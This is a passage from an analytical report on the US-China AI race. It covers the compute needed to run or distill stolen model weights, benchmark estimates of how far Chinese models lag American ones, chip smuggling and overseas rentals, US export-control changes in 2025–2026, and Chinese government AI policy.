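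Running one copy of a stolen model takes few chips. Seven Ascend 950DTs have just enough memory for a trillion 8-bit weights, and a working service might use 16 to leave room for users' text. At 16 chips per copy, 100,000 chips could run about 6,250 copies, each answering many requests at once. That is plenty for an intelligence agency, but serving hundreds of millions of people would take far more. The thief would also need software to run the model on Ascend chips, and Yu had to make twelve code changes to run even an openly published model on them.

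The stolen model would fall behind as its developer released better ones, but China could also use it as a teacher to train new models, a process called distillation. With the weights, Chinese developers wouldn't need fake accounts or face limits on use, and they could see the probability the teacher gives to every possible token instead of only the answer it chose. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A saving of that size would make up for a 26-fold shortage of chips, though only for reaching roughly the teacher's level. DistilBERT was also tiny by today's standards, and nobody has shown that a frontier model can be distilled with so small a share of its training compute.

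### If AI systems do the research

Stolen weights would matter most if the model could do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner warned in Situational Awareness that if China stole such a model and took fewer precautions, it could overtake the United States.

China would still be short of chips to run AI researchers and carry out their experiments. Suppose both countries have the same model, America can run 26 times as many copies, and America pauses for six months for safety checks. If progress is proportional to the number of copies, China achieves in those 26 weeks what America could in one. Extra researchers usually add less than proportionally, because they duplicate work or wait for one another. If progress grows with the square root of their number, China achieves what America could in about five weeks. Either way, China would pull ahead during the pause. Because China would keep working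 after America resumed, America would take about one week to catch up in the first case and a little over six in the second.

If the progress from each increase in research effort is above a certain threshold, every improvement to the AI researchers makes the next one come faster, and the country with more copies would then pull away at an accelerating rate. Epoch AI finds that current estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If the best new methods work only on large clusters, both countries would slow down as they ran short of compute, China first. Automated researchers might also find methods that need much less compute, which would help the country with fewer chips more than any method it could steal today.

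## How close are Chinese models to American ones, and why?

The best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026 on broad tests of ability, and further behind on some of the hardest hacking tasks. The gap is small given that Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power a year as Huawei. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they import, get from smugglers or rent abroad, and they have trained strong models with far less compute than American developers. In November 2026 the US government restricted these rentals, which could widen the gap in 2027.

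### What the tests found

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged closed ones by an average of four months. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older model.

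Edwards and Emberson did not compare countries, but the best open-weight models of that period were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, which scored 150.0, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out in November, five months before Kimi K2.6.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. To combine the results, it used a formula from school testing:

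**chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

CAISI estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, based on which models solve which tasks. On its scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

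In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

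These lags show which older American model a Chinese one has caught up with, but not how far American models have advanced since. In April, AISI had seen some of its largest jumps ever, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* then compared Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 with the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of the network attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target program, but the best American models did so in about half.

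Kimi K3 looked much stronger on general benchmarks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked it third in the world in July. By September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released several new models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched an American model only 3.4 months older on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index.

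Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI, as a US government agency, may have a political agenda. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag than the three months it had measured for 2023 to 2025, while AISI found a shorter one. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

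*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at only about 3%, the smallest on record. That figure is a difference in scores, which is a poor measure of how far behind Chinese models are in time or how well they do on harder tasks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics exam and 33 points behind on a test of abstract reasoning.

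### Do the tests understate the gap?

Benchmarks with public questions probably flatter Chinese models, because developers can train towards them. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it included two whose questions developers can't freely download:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
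|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | from a public collection | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

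DeepSeek's model trailed the others most on the two less accessible tests and on hacking. The hacking challenges come from a public collection, so familiarity with the questions can't fully explain this pattern. The first two tests are also so easy for current models that any gap would be small.

Other comparisons also suggest a gap longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate gives eight months, the same as CAISI's result. On a new Epoch AI test, in which models have to interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

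American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results, so its estimate leaves out part of the American lead.

Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that their questions don't reach the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. In the Kimi K3 tests, the evaluators switched off the safeguards that make public versions of American models refuse hacking requests. That is the right way to measure ability, but it exaggerates the gap between the models available to ordinary users.

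Taking all this together, six to eight months is a more likely figure for general ability than four.

### Why is the lag so short?

If effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a lag of four to eight months means American developers have 2.3 to 5.3 times as much effective compute as Chinese ones. A 26-fold gap in chips should have put China much further behind.

One reason it hasn't is that a competitive model has needed only a small part of a country's chips. Epoch AI's data include estimates of how many operations developers used to train some models:

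| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points lower than GPT-5, which is well within the margin of error, and used about an eleventh of the compute. It used less than a third as much compute as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be at least ten times too high to erase the difference.

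Training Kimi K2.5 would take 5,000 H100s about 34 days at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. Chinese companies will make more than 200 times that many H100-equivalents in 2026. A chip shortage therefore didn't prevent a training run of this size. It mostly limits the experiments beforehand, the number of users a company can serve afterwards and the size of the next model. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, according to The Business Times, compared with 750 billion in the model behind its latest release.

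Moonshot also had the advantage of releasing Kimi K2.5 later, 173 days after GPT-5. If methods improve threefold a year, that delay is worth 1.7 times as much compute, and if they improve tenfold, three times as much. The remaining factor of about four to seven must come from Moonshot's own methods, from imitation or from errors in the compute estimates.

There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories have made their models more efficient. They have published methods that save compute, which other researchers can test. DeepSeek's models are also cheap to run: AISI estimated that a long hacking attempt cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. List prices reflect profit margins as well as efficiency, so they don't measure the size of the technical advantage.

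The newest evidence that imitation helps Chinese models comes from American companies' efforts to make distillation harder. People familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that the new safeguards had slowed both companies, which suggests that Claude's and GPT's answers had been useful to them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that imitation also explains why Kimi K3 does so much better on general tests than on hacking. A model that learns from another's answers improves most on the kinds of task for which its developer collected answers.

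A less likely explanation is that Chinese developers caught up by devoting more of their compute to training. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could spend enormous amounts of compute on research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Moonshot may be an exception, since it rents much of its compute specifically for training.

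### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Several of China's best-known models ran on Nvidia chips that their developers bought legally. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 A100s before the first American controls in October 2022. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 had slower links between chips than the H100 but did arithmetic just as fast. The United States banned its sale to China in 2023.

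Nvidia then designed the H20, which does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads from memory slightly faster. This makes it weak for training models but good for running them to answer users. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in 2024, which together would do only as much arithmetic as about 150,000 H100s.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that sellers in China moved at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. In December 2025 US prosecutors said a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters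 that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

Renting computing capacity abroad let Chinese companies use the newest chips without importing them, and it was generally legal until November 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Someone who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that computing capacity inside China could not replace what the company rents abroad.

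### How much of China's AI compute is foreign-made?

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies bought from it in 2026. Customers headquartered in China spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia in the three months to 26 July, about 8% of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). This can include chips for data centres outside China, as well as graphics cards for games and other products. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 316,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the about 220,000 that Huawei makes in an average quarter.

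The low case below assumes that half of the money bought AI chips and smuggling stopped. The high case assumes that all of it bought AI chips and smuggling continued at the middle estimate for 2024. Both assume that the year's other three quarters were similar.

| H100-equivalents added in 2026 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought by Chinese companies | 630,000 | 1,260,000 |
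| Smuggled chips | 0 | 140,000 |
| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Share that is foreign-made | 36% | 56% |
| Share if Ascends with foreign memory also count as foreign | 58% | 71% |

The last row matters because about 43% of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 chips depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. On either definition, foreign factories make a large part of the compute that Chinese companies are adding. The true share is probably higher, since these figures leave out chips that Chinese developers rent from non-Chinese operators. The Institute for Progress's projections for 2026 also imply a higher share. It expected smuggling to cut America's lead in new compute from 31-fold to 10-fold, which would mean that about two thirds of the compute China added came from smuggled chips.

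Foreign chips make the short lag much less surprising. If Chinese and American methods are equally good, the Federal Reserve's estimate of a 5.3-fold gap in existing computing capacity implies a lag of eight months, which is what CAISI measured. The match is partly luck, because the inputs are very uncertain, but it suggests that a country's stock of chips predicts the quality of its models better than its chip production does.

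### US chip policy, from the H20 to the H200

American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. By August it had agreed to license them in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. In September, China's internet regulator reportedly ordered companies including Alibaba and ByteDance not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

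On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and has nearly twice the memory. Under rules the Commerce Department set in January 2026, officials would judge each application individually, laboratories in the United States would test the chips, and Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers.

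Beijing hesitated over whether to admit Nvidia's H200 chips. In mid-January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let them in. About two weeks later, it reported that the Chinese government had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for a few large companies. In late February, Nvidia said it had licences for small quantities but had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would admit the chips.

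The United States tightened controls again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule began requiring licences for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Under guidance from 1 December, some operators that already serve such customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Fraza, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider possible smuggling routes.

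Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Kimi K4 might then arrive in mid-2027. A developer that is six months behind on release day and releases a model every six months is up to 12 months behind just before its next release. With a year between releases, it would be up to 18 months behind. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between. The effect depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants and on whether Moonshot finds enough capacity in Europe, where it has been trying to rent more.

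### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of strict chip controls, resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's statement gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Jensen Huang resigns from NVIDIA, Colette Kress appointed as Interim CEO*. The resignation followed press reports about his personal relationships, including one with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported that US officials had concluded the executive was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denies this. When Huang resigned, neither he nor Nvidia had been accused of passing on information or breaking export rules.

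Huang was out for 11 days. Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump publicly called for his return (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence that Huang had acted unlawfully, and that Nvidia should keep investigating its own compliance with export controls.

The affair drew attention to smuggling. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). Huang said in October that Nvidia had counted all its chips at Megaspeed. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked the administration to preserve its records on Nvidia's exports to China, and three House committees arranged to interview Huang, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates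 Jensen Huang as CEO*. The rule on overseas data centres took effect while Huang was not CEO, but no report links the two events.

Huang argues that the controls strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In an interview recorded before the scandal, he called American policy a mistake that would be "hard to unwind" (Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*). He has a point in the long run, since developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to help improve Huawei's software. But Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make. Until its factories catch up with demand, more Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

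### Is the Chinese government racing?

China's main AI policy, the "AI+" plan its cabinet issued in August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through industry, science, consumer services, health care and government. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also calls for better models and more computing power, but it sets no target for building AGI or overtaking American laboratories. This emphasis differs from the all-out effort Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to make once it understood what AGI would mean.

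China also invests far less in AI than the United States. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and later said it would spend more. Meta invested about $72 billion in 2025 alone, mostly in data centres and equipment.

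Private spending figures leave out much of what China spends. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with more than half of it from the government. That is still much less than American companies spent. Some Chinese companies would spend more if they could get the chips. Tencent spent less than planned in 2025 and blamed the supply of AI chips.

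Chinese developers have said that a lack of compute holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's V3.2 paper says the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek trained it with less compute. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, warned in January 2026 that the gap with America might be widening.

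Despite these complaints, the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell. In late 2025 it also reportedly told data centres with state funding to stop using foreign AI chips. If it wanted the best possible model within a year or two, it would probably let its companies buy every Nvidia chip they could. It seems willing to accept weaker models for now to depend less on the United States.

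### Signs of mobilisation

The same choices could be part of a plan to compete over a longer period. A country that expects to lose access to American chips has good reason to guarantee orders for its own chipmakers, even if that slows its progress for a year or two. In May 2024 China set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to use the "whole-nation system", China's term for concentrating state resources on one goal, to become self-reliant in AI. That October, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in several technologies, including chips.

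The mobilisation is already visible in chipmaking. The secret EUV project in Shenzhen, the reported orders for SMIC to share its 7nm processes with Hua Hong, and the cheap electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips all fit a national effort. There are fewer signs of one in model development, where Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu still compete for chips and staff and publish much of their work. The government has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees, which suggests that it sees their knowledge as strategically valuable.

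If China decided to race, the government could order companies to pool their existing chips within weeks. Half of Huawei's yearly output would be enough for a training run about as large as a leading American company's. Making more chips would take years, because SMIC already waits more than 24 months for some of its equipment.
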